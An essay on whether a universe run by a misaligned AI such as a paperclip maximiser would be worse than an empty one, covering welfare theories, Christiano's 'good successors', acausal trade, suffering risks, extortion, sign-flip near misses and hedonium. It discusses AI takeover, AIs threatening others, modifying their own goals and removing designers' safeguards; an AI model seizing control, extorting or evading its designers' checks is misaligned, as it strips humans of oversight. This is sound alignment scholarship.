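Even if paperclips are worthless, making them might be good for the AI. Whether it is depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have three main theories. Welfare could consist of getting what you want, of having pleasant experiences, or of having certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty.

A successful paperclip maximiser gets much of what it wants. If satisfying desires is good whatever they are for, its success makes the universe better, and on some versions of this view the AI needn't be conscious. But it isn't clear how much one AI's satisfaction should count. If we count it like one person's, the whole universe contains about as much welfare as one very contented human, but if we weight it by the size of the mind or the strength of the desire, the total could be enormous. The maximiser might also never be fully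 satisfied, since it could always have had more paperclips.

Unsatisfied desires also count, and the AI may create many of them. It could build intelligent workers who want something else and force them to make paperclips. If there are many AIs and each wants to copy itself, most may have only enough resources to keep running, so their main desire goes unmet. If the ruling AI's satisfaction is worth 1,000 and it runs a million workers whose frustrated desires are worth −0.01 each, the total is −9,000. Alternatively, machines less clever than a honeybee might do nearly all the work, leaving very few desires, satisfied or unsatisfied. Beings in other parts of the universe may also care what happens here, and a view that counts everyone's desires has to include theirs.

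Carlsmith thinks we should give some weight to what other agents want, even when their goals seem pointless to us. But he rejects the view that satisfying preferences is all that matters, partly because it would have to count the preferences of sadists. He imagines waking up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclippers who don't suffer but aren't very happy either. He thinks that even someone powerful enough to replace their factories with something more fun should mostly leave them alone. That is a reason to respect paperclippers who already exist, but it doesn't show that a universe full of them is better than an empty one, because we can respect someone's preferences without thinking we should create more people who share them.

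If welfare consists of pleasant experiences, an AI has to be able to feel something to have any welfare. It might enjoy making paperclips, much as a person can enjoy owning an expensive watch. But an AI can also pursue an outcome without getting any feeling from achieving it. In standard neural network training, an algorithm measures the network's performance and adjusts the network, which never receives the measurement as an input. Training on rewards therefore doesn't show that the AI has anything like pleasure.

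As of 2026, there is no generally accepted test for consciousness in AI systems, and the main theories give different criteria for it. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many specialised processes at once, which a computer could presumably do. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware, and it implies that ordinary digital computers have almost none, whatever software they run. Other theorists think consciousness requires a living body. We can't settle the question by asking the systems, because language models learn from human writing how conscious beings talk about themselves. The evidence about an AI that nobody has built yet is even weaker, and even if we could prove it was conscious, we wouldn't know whether its experiences were pleasant.

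The paperclipper's universe looks more promising at first if value comes from a list of objective goods, such as knowledge, achievement, friendship and beauty. To convert galaxies, the paperclipper would need to understand a lot of physics and complete engineering projects far beyond anything humans have managed. One of Yudkowsky's critics asked how a civilisation that had mastered fusion, space travel and dismantling planets could be dull. But it's debatable whether knowledge is good for a machine that feels nothing, and a paperclipper has no obvious use for friendship or beauty. It might also find the best way to make paperclips early on, then spend billions of years repeating the process and learning almost nothing more.

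### Minds that the AI makes as tools

The AI might also create conscious minds without caring about them. It would have to run mines, factories and spacecraft, and conscious workers might be the most efficient way to do it. If the AI designed them to enjoy their work, or to want nothing else, their lives could be good. But they could also be miserable, which would make the universe worse.

A misaligned AI might want certain things to exist, and those things might happen to have valuable experiences. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks the total value of those experiences would probably still be too small to matter, because nobody would be trying to make it large.

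Suppose the AI uses 1% of its resources for conscious workers, and each unit of those resources produces a thousandth as much value as it would in the best feasible future. The workers would then be worth one hundred-thousandth of that future, which is close to zero on Forethought's scale. But an ideal society across the whole Milky Way is worth only one 20-billionth of that future, so the workers would be worth the same as 200,000 such societies. Christiano's argument gives us a good reason to prefer a future that somebody is trying to make good, but much less reason to think the AI's universe is no better than an empty one.

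One commenter in a later debate disagreed that by-products are minor. They expected most of an AI civilisation's experiences to happen during work, because production makes further production possible while consumption only uses things up. If so, whether the workers' lives were good or bad would matter more than anything their rulers enjoyed.

### Christiano's good successors

A paperclipper is an extreme case of misaligned AI. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano uses "unaligned" for any AI that isn't trying to do what we want, which includes everything from paperclippers to AIs with admirable goals of their own. He asks which of these AIs we should be happy to see flourish.

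Christiano warns against confusing sympathy for an AI with approval of its goals. An AI that can suffer deserves decent treatment, but that doesn't make it fit to run the universe. People who trust AIs to do something worthwhile with the universe often think of them as our children. He says it would be just as accurate to think of them as our corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some strange goal derived from profit. He also worries that companies will make AIs that are very good at attracting sympathy, which would make it harder to tell which ones deserve it.

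Christiano considers an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. In this standard gamble, if extinction is worth 0 and the aligned AI's future is worth *A*, the successor's future has to be worth more than 0.9 × *A*. This is demanding, because an AI whose universe was worth half of *A* would fail even though that universe would be far better than nothing.

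Christiano's argument that some unaligned AIs would pass begins with the golden rule. He wants to help people in poverty who can give him nothing in return, largely because he would want their help if their positions were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens. If aligning an AI is very hard, humans could insist on keeping control because we got here first, but we would risk going extinct or building an AI that nobody would be happy with. A good citizen of the universe might hand control to an alien mind instead. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if we and the AI were, in effect, random draws from the same range of possible civilisations. He is less sure about real AIs, because they would almost certainly differ from us in ways that matter.

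To remove those differences, he imagines an impractical way of building an AI. We simulate a planet like Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation. Just before its people reach our level of technology, we show them the real world and give them control of it. Because they run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, they could soon overtake us. They would also be in a better position to align their own AIs, which wouldn't think much faster than they do.

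If every civilisation did this, each would in effect give up its own world and gain control of another. Christiano thinks this would be much better than each taking a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations would keep their own worlds and accept somebody else's as well. So before handing over control, we would test whether the simulated people would make the same offer in our position. If only one civilisation in ten passed, we would have to run about ten simulations.

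Christiano adds an argument that even a selfish person might accept. We can't rule out that we are the simulated civilisation and that somebody is testing us. If so, being willing to hand over control is how we get out. He admits that the whole plan is "completely insane" and that he finds the reasoning very confusing.

One critic pointed out that a civilisation running a perfect simulation of another must have more computing power than the one it simulates. Control could then pass only to smaller and smaller civilisations, unless we could predict what the aliens would do without simulating everything. Making that prediction might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could also test the aliens under many conditions, and even recruit some of them to explain the rest.

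Another critic said these aliens would be good successors only because their values were already close enough to ours. That seems right. A universe can be very good even if the beings in charge aren't trying to serve us, as long as they have something like our history and our concern for others. But the example gives us no reason to think better of a paperclipper's universe. Christiano still thinks we should build an aligned AI if we can, because that would leave us time to work out which successors deserve control.

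### Are humans any better?

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that, for a total utilitarian, a future under unaligned AIs might be about as valuable as one under humans. He didn't compare it with an empty universe, but if he is right and the human future would be good, the AIs' universe would be much better than nothing.

Barnett points out that utilitarians count happiness or satisfied desires no matter whose they are. He expects advanced AIs to be conscious, because consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people think both humans and octopuses have it, yet their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He also doubts that AIs trained on human writing will want anything as arbitrary as paperclips, because they will learn human ideas about what is valuable, and these will probably influence their goals.

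Barnett then argues that humans set a low standard. Few people are total utilitarians or want to fill the universe with happy minds. When people deliberately create conscious beings, they often do so for other reasons, as when they breed animals for meat. Many would rather keep a landscape natural than cover it with data centres, even if these could support huge numbers of happy minds. He expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. A small population of very rich humans might then produce less total welfare than a much larger population of poorer AIs.

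One critic replied that nearly all the value in either future would come from people deliberately trying to create it. Resources aimed at producing good lives could achieve so much more than ordinary economic activity that a small minority of altruists might account for most of the total. Suppose 90% of resources belong to people who mainly want status and 10% to people who want to do as much good as possible. The status-seekers might compete over land on Earth and the most attractive stars, leaving the altruists to buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. The comparison then depends on whether AIs would include a similar minority, and Barnett's evidence that they would be conscious doesn't settle that.

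Another critic used a toy model to explain why he expected misaligned AIs to do worse than humans. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values, one of which is yours. Humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours, and share resources equally, so your values get a thousandth of the resources. If an AI's values were drawn at random from the full million, your values would get a millionth on average. On these assumptions, human control is a thousand times better for you.

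Barnett answered that our descendants may not share our values either, but we don't usually regard the next generation as a disaster. He also doubted that utilitarian values are so rare. He argued that creating many good experiences is a fairly simple goal, which other intelligent beings might arrive at as easily as different civilisations arrived at building pyramids. The critic thought people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AIs may lack. Barnett replied that people on the autism spectrum seem, anecdotally, more likely to be utilitarians, although they are often said to share other people's emotions less. The critic doubted that we could infer much from a pattern among humans about minds so unlike ours.

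Part of this dispute was about the word "unaligned". Barnett meant AIs that developers had trained hard to seem kind and helpful, even if their preferences didn't end up exactly human. His critic said they might agree if he meant this, because it would be fairly successful alignment. But a misaligned optimiser probably lacks at least some of the values its makers intended, including a reluctance to seize power. That makes Barnett's optimistic picture less likely, though the optimiser might still care about other minds' happiness.

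### Trading with distant civilisations

An AI that values paperclips but not happiness might still create some happiness if another agent made paperclips in return. The two could cooperate without communicating if they could predict each other's choices, which is called acausal trade.

A paperclipper might control one region of the universe while a civilisation that wants as many happy lives as possible controls another, so far away that no signal can travel between them. Suppose a galaxy in the paperclipper's region can produce either one unit of paperclips or two units of happy lives, and a galaxy in the civilisation's region can produce either one unit of happy lives or two units of paperclips. If each uses one galaxy for the other's purposes, each loses one unit of what it wants and gains two.

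The paperclipper and the civilisation can't sign a contract or check that the other has kept its side. But each might know enough about the kinds of minds that exist to predict what the other would do. The paperclipper would then create happy lives because it predicts that the civilisation will make paperclips only if it expects the paperclipper to do its part.

This trade adds two units of happy lives to the paperclipper's region. But the civilisation creates one unit fewer at home, so the paperclipper's existence adds only one unit to the universe as a whole.

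The trade also depends on how both sides make decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its choice. The paperclipper's choice can't affect the other region, so under that theory it should keep its galaxy. Agents have a reason to trade only if they give weight to what their choices reveal about the choices of others, or follow policies they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would reason like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse include failing to trade acausally, or trading badly, among the ways that even a prosperous human future could lose most of its value. Some people expect the gains from trade to be large, and one alignment researcher guessed that it might account for half the value of a misaligned AI's universe.

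Wei Dai, who developed one of the decision theories people use to think about such trades, replied that the AI's influence elsewhere could easily be harmful. Agents that can predict some distant AIs might be able to manipulate them, and a misaligned AI could compete with better civilisations to do so. Dai thinks our universe may be such a small part of everything that exists that this influence matters more than anything the AI does here. An empty universe has no such influence, so on this view a misaligned AI could be worse than nothing even if trade led it to create only happy lives here.

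The researcher who had made the guess about trade doubted that size would make influence elsewhere so important. If our universe is a tiny part of everything, distant agents should care correspondingly little about what happens in it, and its controller would have little to bargain with. He also thought that carrying out threats wastes resources. He guessed that agents would extort no more than 5% of all usable resources, while trade might add about 10% to the value of our universe, but said he was wildly uncertain about both figures. Dai was also very uncertain, but Dai's best guess was that a misaligned AI's control of the universe would be worse than nothing.

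## What could make it worse than nothing?

If a misaligned AI's machinery includes minds, they could experience severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor (2017) call this a suffering risk, or s-risk, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*.

A universe with that much suffering could still be better than an empty one. Suppose one being in a thousand lives in agony and the other 999 live well. If the population is large enough, there is more suffering than in all of Earth's history, yet the universe may still be far better than nothing on the total view, which adds up the wellbeing in every life. Sotala and Gloor distinguish this from a universe in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones, counting everyone who will ever live. If each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable life as −1, the total falls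 below zero only when miserable lives outnumber happy ones. For people who give suffering more weight than happiness, a smaller share of miserable lives would be enough to make the universe worse than nothing.

### Workers that feel pain

Pain is useful to animals. It makes a dog pull its paw out of the fire and keep away from fires afterwards. Since so many kinds of animal have pain or something like it, Sotala and Gloor suggest that it may be the simplest way to get this behaviour. An AI that builds robots or programs to work for it might give them pain for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor, following the writer Brian Tomasik, call such workers "suffering subroutines".

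The AI's workers might feel pain but almost no pleasure. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative and positive emotions have different functions. Each negative emotion prompts a fairly specific response. Fear makes us run, for example, and disgust makes us get rid of something. Joy makes us play, which gradually builds skills, strength and friendships. An AI in full control might want workers with fixed responses to trouble. It would have little use for workers who make friends and gather resources, since it could supply whatever the job required. Its workers could then feel fear and pain but almost no joy, and a universe of such lives would be worse than an empty one even if each worker suffered only mildly. But the hypothesis is about human emotions, and the AI would still want its workers to learn skills that helped with the job, so it might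 find a use for something like enjoyment.

Whether the AI would create many suffering workers also depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI might run enormous numbers of them without intending to cause suffering. If suffering requires something more, such as a particular kind of self-model, the AI might create few or no minds that suffer. The workers might also not need pain to function. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that steer by "gradients of bliss", moving from lesser pleasure towards greater pleasure without feeling bad. An AI that cared about all minds would choose a design like this, but a paperclipper would do so only if it made at least as many paperclips.

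Even an AI with admirable goals might build workers that suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. Sotala and Gloor imagine a utilitarian AI that takes this figure literally. If robots that can't suffer took one day longer to design, waiting for them would lose more than 8 billion billion potential lives, so the AI would send robots that suffer. An AI that cared only about humans, or about minds much like ours, wouldn't give the robots' suffering any weight.

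The number of lives could be huge because software is easy to copy. Electronic circuits are also much faster than brain cells. *Digital Minds*, an overview of open research questions, raises the possibility that a digital mind could experience many lifetimes in a few hours. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a possible outcome in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work in terrible conditions.

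### Minds inside simulations

An AI might also create minds to study them. It could simulate human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through various situations to learn how people behave, and delete them afterwards. Bostrom calls this "mind crime".

The AI could also have reasons to simulate whole planets. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests that it might rerun evolution from many starting points to find out how common intelligent aliens are, what they tend to want and whether they build AIs of their own. This information would be useful even to a paperclipper, because aliens could compete with it for galaxies. If the simulated animals could feel, each run would repeat millions of years of hunger, disease and violent death. In that case, Christiano's plan to find a good successor by rerunning evolution would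 cause the same suffering, despite his good intentions.

None of this suffering would occur if the AI could get its answers from simulations too crude to feel anything. Weather forecasters don't track every molecule of air, and an AI might not need detailed simulations to predict people or animals well enough. It might not need many runs either, since it would probably learn less about aliens from each run than from the one before. An AI that cared about simulated minds would avoid making them suffer. Simulated lives can also be happy, so Sotala and Gloor claim only that the balance could be negative, depending on what the simulations contain.

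### Threats and conflict

Workers and simulated animals would suffer because the AI doesn't care about them, whereas a threat to cause suffering works only if somebody else does care. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which Alice, who is indifferent to animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she uses the resources for things he thinks worthless. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. A misaligned AI could do the same to an alien civilisation that cares about suffering, and it would have a reason to threaten whatever the aliens found most horrible.

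This requires at least two powerful agents. A paperclipper that controlled everything within reach could threaten only civilisations at its borders, or distant ones it could influence acausally. On its way to power, it might also threaten humans or rival AIs.

The greatest harm comes when a threat fails and somebody carries it out. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton explains why even very intelligent agents might fight instead of predicting the outcome and agreeing to it. One side may not know how strong or determined the other is, and may gamble that it will back down. If neither can make binding promises, one may attack now because it expects the other to be stronger later. Or each may commit itself to accepting no less than 60% of the disputed galaxies, expecting the other to give way.

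AIs might be better than humans at avoiding some of these conflicts. They could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a new AI whose goal is to uphold their treaty. But early AIs might be able to start a war before they could do either. Neither would help if two AIs had each committed to taking 60% before learning what the other had done. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a similar analysis to conflict between AIs and humans, and argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

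An AI might also want its opponent to suffer. Clifton thinks pure spite is quite unlikely, but milder forms could come from training. If developers select whichever AI outscores its opponents, an AI can succeed by lowering its opponents' scores as well as by raising its own. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might change its own goals to make threats or resist blackmail. So a paperclipper that starts out indifferent to suffering might not stay that way.

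Suppose agents spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and create the worst suffering they can. If the worst use of resources is as bad as the best use is good, this suffering is worth −0.01, on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and the best possible universe is worth 1. A flourishing human future could still be good overall despite that loss. A paperclipper's universe may contain almost nothing good, in which case the same 1% would make it worse than nothing. The 1% is only an example, and little published research exists that could give a better figure. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into threats closely, and that researchers hesitate to publish about them because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

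One proposed defence against extortion is to give an AI a "surrogate goal". Its designers would choose something harmless, such as simulating clouds, and make the AI respond to a threat to do it exactly as it would to a threat against the things they care about. An extortionist could then get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds. If negotiations failed, the extortionist would carry out that harmless threat instead of damaging what the designers care about.

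### Life that the AI displaces

A misaligned AI can also do harm without making anyone suffer, by taking resources that others would have used well. This is why Anna ranked a paperclipper as worse than human extinction, but not worse than a permanently empty universe.

Anna's one in ten chance of another species building a good future was invented. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, a LessWrong post, attempts a real estimate. It estimates that if humanity never spread into space, other civilisations would eventually claim at least 84% of the resources we could have used. It also assumes that aliens would get about 90% as much value from them as we would. Together, these figures imply that roughly 75% of the value we could have created would be created without us, unless a misaligned AI from Earth claimed the resources first.

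How much worse a misaligned AI would be than human extinction then depends on how often aliens align their own AIs, which the post assumes is about as often as we would. In its optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of building an aligned AI, which would certainly spread into space, while half of misaligned AIs would also spread. Two-thirds of the civilisations that spread are therefore aligned. If an aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned AI is worth 0 in itself, what aliens would do with our resources is worth 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.5. A misaligned AI that took those resources would be worse than human extinction by that amount. In the pessimistic scenario, the chance of alignment is only 1%, and the same calculation gives about 0.015, because our misaligned AI would mostly displace other misaligned AIs.

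These figures depend on uncertain assumptions. The 84% applies only if we accept some form of evidential decision theory, which treats our choices as evidence about what our copies elsewhere will do. The post calls its guess about how well aliens would use resources speculative. Anyone who expects most alien lives to be miserable would also see displacing the aliens as a benefit, unless the AI had to fight them for the territory. The Center on Long-Term Risk includes such wars among the ways an AI could cause astronomical suffering, since two civilisations spreading through space could meet along a vast frontier.

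### Near misses

Tomasik argues in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI whose goals are almost right could create a worse universe than an AI that doesn't care about us at all. He calls this a near miss because the attempt to give the AI the right goals almost succeeded.

In Tomasik's simplest example, SignFlip, an AI is built to maximise *V*, a perfect description of human values. Then a cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake turns *V* into −*V*. The AI now pursues whatever humans value least, and fills galaxies with torment. The result is worse the more accurately *V* describes our values. If campaigners had persuaded the designers to include insect welfare in *V*, the AI would torment insects too.

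Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, since error-correcting memory and independent checks should catch such a mistake. But people make sign errors in ordinary life. In 2016, hackers sent a fraudulent email to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A member of the campaign's IT staff replied that it was "legitimate", which did more harm than a reply of gibberish would have. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

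His other example, MisconfiguredMinds, is a little more realistic. People ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind suffers much less than a victim of SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to hurt them. But there are a great many of them, because the AI uses its resources to make minds rather than paperclips.

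Sotala and Gloor describe similar failures. An AI that learned its values from history might give too little weight to preventing pain and too much to ideas like one from Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might give women improper dreams. Designers could also instruct an AI to give every living human a planet or galaxy to rule as they liked. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty, because some of the rulers would enjoy it.

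An almost-aligned AI may be more dangerous than an indifferent one because it has a reason to create minds like ours, and its goals may contain a description of what such minds most dread. Tomasik pictures the risk of such a near miss rising and then falling as alignment research progresses. The risk is roughly zero with no alignment research, because nobody has pointed the AI towards human values, and zero again with perfect alignment. He doesn't know which side of the peak we are on.

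Tomasik isn't sure that near misses cause more suffering overall, either. An AI that had learned most human values might refuse to create the worst agony, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclipper running simulations would have no such limit. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create very few minds that can feel anything. He worries mainly about the few near misses that resemble SignFlip, which could be so terrible that they matter even if they are very unlikely.

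### Keeping away from the worst designs

*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in Arbital's online guide to AI alignment, defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI that would produce something worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes choosing a design so different from any such AI that no small error could turn it into one.

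A misaligned AI may be unlikely to cause outcomes worse than death. Most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to rearrange the universe in ways that merely kill us. To create something like hell, it would have to aim for very particular outcomes. This reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile. If an AI with arbitrary goals is very unlikely to create the best possible lives, it is also very unlikely to create the worst.

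An AI powerful enough to save the world could probably destroy it after a small change to its design, so we can't keep the design as far from ordinary catastrophes as from the worst outcomes. The entry compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 and gets 34. It is very similar to one that gets −34, but we don't worry much about the similarity and just try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. With the worst outcomes, we could prevent errors and also keep the design far enough away that an error wouldn't lead to them.

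A single flipped sign could turn an AI that contains *V* into one that maximises −*V*. An AI that contains *V* is also easier to extort, because the most effective threat against it is the outcome that *V* ranks lowest. One apparent solution is for designers to give the AI a decoy, a harmless thing that it regards as worse than anything else, such as a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it. If the AI's goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips.

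The AI would probably remove the decoy. It would realise that people would only ever produce the paper because the AI hated it, so it would build a successor without that hatred. Designers might get around this by choosing something that would occasionally happen anyway, so that the AI still had a reason to prevent it. But the entry's preferred approach is never to give an early AI a complete description of human values. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all major side effects except those its operators had approved. When people labelled examples for it, they would mark death and everything worse than death just as "bad". Reversing the AI's goals then wouldn't direct it towards hell, because those goals wouldn't distinguish hell from death.

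One commenter objected that such an AI would be indifferent between death and something worse, so it wouldn't, for example, help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because to learn that somebody values being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain. An AI trained on human writing would also know a great deal about what people dread, whatever its goals were. That knowledge might be harmless while its goals made no use of it, but the AI could use it to choose a threat.

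### Suffering as a by-product and suffering as a goal

Suffering in a paperclipper's factories and simulations is a by-product. In SignFlip, it is the AI's goal. An agent that carries out a threat creates suffering deliberately, but only as a means to something else. An AI that aims at suffering can use far more of its resources to create it and can make it far more intense.

In this illustration, the numbers are invented, and goods and bads weigh equally. A universe devoted entirely to the worst possible suffering is worth −1.

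| | Chance | Share of resources | Intensity, compared with the worst possible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering as a by-product | Certain | One millionth | 1% | −0.00000001 |
| Suffering as the goal | 1 in 10,000 | All | 100% | −0.0001 |

The small chance of fully optimised suffering is, in expectation, 10,000 times as bad as the suffering guaranteed to arise as a by-product. Optimised suffering matters more than the by-product unless its probability is below 1 in 100 million. Even so, the by-product alone is bad enough to cancel out the good of 200 ideal societies, each the size of the Milky Way.

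The result depends on the invented numbers. If suffering workers used 1% of the AI's resources instead of a millionth, the by-product would be worth −0.0001, the same as the chance of optimised suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk does expect most of the suffering to come from a few rare and terrible scenarios, much as a few very large wars account for most war deaths. But this is an analogy with human disasters, and we can't infer from it how likely the worst AI scenarios are.

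Tomasik uses a similar calculation to ask whether giving an AI a concern for suffering could backfire. He supposes that the future will contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that eliminated suffering would reduce it by that millionth, while SignFlip, which reverses the AI's goal, would produce the maximum. If the chance of SignFlip were greater than one in a million, trying to specify this concern would do more harm than good. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't endorse its conclusion, but it explains why people who want to prevent suffering worry about such unlikely errors. Someone who wanted paperclips would have much less to fear from a reversed goal, because most futures contain very few paperclips anyway.

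Some people worry less about suffering as a by-product because they expect an efficient AI to eliminate it. Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, thinks humans are generally "not evil, just lazy". We keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have similarly reduced the demand for forced labour. If suffering wastes energy or distracts workers, a paperclipper will design workers that don't suffer. Any suffering that remains may be negligible per unit of computation, because the AI would optimise its computers for work, not feeling. It would also eventually turn most of its resources into paperclips, leaving relatively little for workers.

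The same reasoning led Christiano to dismiss accidental happiness, and it suggests that by-product suffering would be tiny compared with the worst possible outcome. But the pursuit of efficiency also led to factory farms, and people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Bostrom points out that we don't know whether happy minds are the most productive, since anxious or unhappy ones might work harder. If painless workers were even 0.1% slower, a paperclipper would choose the ones that suffered. Even a tiny amount of suffering can make a universe worse than an empty one if there is nothing good to outweigh it.

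The researcher Carl Shulman has a more general argument for optimism. If some people used matter to create as much pleasure as possible, that pleasure could outweigh all the incidental suffering elsewhere. Others might deliberately create suffering, but if pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce, even a slight tendency towards kindness would make the total positive. Sotala and Gloor note that this reasoning fails if a single AI without compassion controls everything and prevents anyone from creating optimised pleasure. A paperclipper would prevent it, because it would use the matter for paperclips.

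Experts disagree about whether even the digital minds that humans create would have good lives overall. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that conscious computer systems are possible and a 50% chance that someone will create one by 2050. Respondents were divided on whether such minds would have good lives, but leaned slightly towards yes. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

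The survey didn't ask specifically about a universe under a misaligned optimiser, where there would be less reason for optimism. Some respondents expected digital minds to have good lives because designers would deliberately make them happy, which a paperclipper would have no reason to do. Others expected bad lives because designers would neglect the minds' welfare or make them suffer during training, and a paperclipper could easily do both.

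## How much does suffering weigh against happiness?

The exchange ratio is the number of units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering. Suppose a misaligned AI runs three happy workers for every miserable one, and each happy worker feels as good as the miserable one feels bad. Each group of four workers is worth +2 if the ratio is 1, 0 if it is 3, and −7 if it is 10.

If the AI ran only miserable workers, its universe would be worse than an empty one at any of these ratios, with each worker counting as −1, −3 or −10 units of happiness. The unit of the scale is the best feasible future, which consists of good things, so anyone who puts a negative number on that scale has assumed, knowingly or not, an exchange ratio between suffering and happiness.

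*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes this moral ratio from a factual one. The moral ratio is how many units of good it takes to balance one unit of bad, and the factual ratio is how many units of bad we should expect for each unit of good. The future is better than nothing if the product of the two is below 1. Somebody who expects one unit of bad for every five of good and has a moral ratio of three gets 1/5 × 3 = 0.6, so the future is good overall. With a moral ratio of ten, the product is 2, and the same future is worse than nothing.

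A ratio of suffering to happiness is unclear unless its units are defined. People who disagree about the ratio may disagree about how intense the worst experience is compared with the best, or about how much a unit of suffering matters morally compared with a unit of happiness of the same intensity. For example, someone who refuses a day of torture in exchange for ten days of bliss may think torture is more than ten times as intense as bliss, or that the two are equally intense but suffering matters more. Facts about minds could change their view of the intensities, but not their view of how much suffering matters at a given intensity.

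### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap to produce?

For designed minds, the energy needed to produce each experience matters too. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagined computer hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy, which he called hedonium, and its opposite, dolorium, which produces as much pain as possible per joule. Hedonium produces *H* units of pleasure per joule, and dolorium produces *D* units of pain. If a civilisation spread across the galaxy and made a fair amount of either, the total pleasure minus pain would be roughly the energy spent on hedonium times *H*, minus the energy spent on dolorium times *D*. Everything else, including all animal life, would be negligible.

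Shulman's default assumption is that *H* equals *D*, since a mind presumably needs as much to reflect on, remember and act on pain as it does for pleasure. In our own experience, the worst pains seem far more intense than the best pleasures, but Shulman thinks evolution explains this. An animal loses all its future chances to reproduce when it dies but gains only one when it mates, so natural selection favored making a deadly injury hurt more than an orgasm pleases. A designer of hedonium isn't trying to keep an animal alive and can set pleasure to its maximum.

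In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that the difference might come from physics. Far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, and it is easy to cause terrible pain by stimulating a nerve but hard to cause great pleasure. If pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, pleasure will always take more energy. Shulman replied that evolution also created this link between pain and disorder. Pain was useful as a sign that the body was failing, and skin damage is easy to detect at a single spot, so animals evolved direct connections between certain nerves and pain. A designed mind wouldn't need to copy them. Gwern answered that a mind that has goals for the outside world and accurate information about it can be satisfied only if the world is as it wants, which takes energy to arrange. That may be true of such minds, but hedonium presumably wouldn't need any information about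 the outside world.

Knutsson, who defends a minimalist view, has a more basic objection. He asks us to imagine someone claiming that a joule produces as many units of fear as of pride. We couldn't check this without knowing what one unit of each is, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. One proposed unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a feeling that a mind can detect. But a machine built to register as many of these tiny steps of pain as possible might not seem to suffer severely, so *H* and *D* could be equal on a measure that nobody cares about.

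We could also define a pain and a pleasure as equally intense when we are morally indifferent between having both and having neither. This gives us a unit, but it also makes the exchange ratio 1 by definition. A classical utilitarian and somebody who gives suffering extra weight could then no longer disagree about the ratio. They would have to disagree about how many units of pain a piece of dolorium produces, which sounds like an empirical question rather than a moral one.

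Knutsson also points out that *H* = *D* is a claim about total amounts. With the same energy, one machine might produce a single pain of intensity 100 and another a hundred pains of intensity 1. Even if the totals for pleasure and pain were equal, the worst possible pain could be much more intense than the best possible pleasure. This doesn't matter to a utilitarian who only sums pleasure and pain, but it matters to anyone who thinks extreme suffering is especially bad. The claim is also only about the energy needed to run the hardware, so dolorium could still be easier to invent or build.

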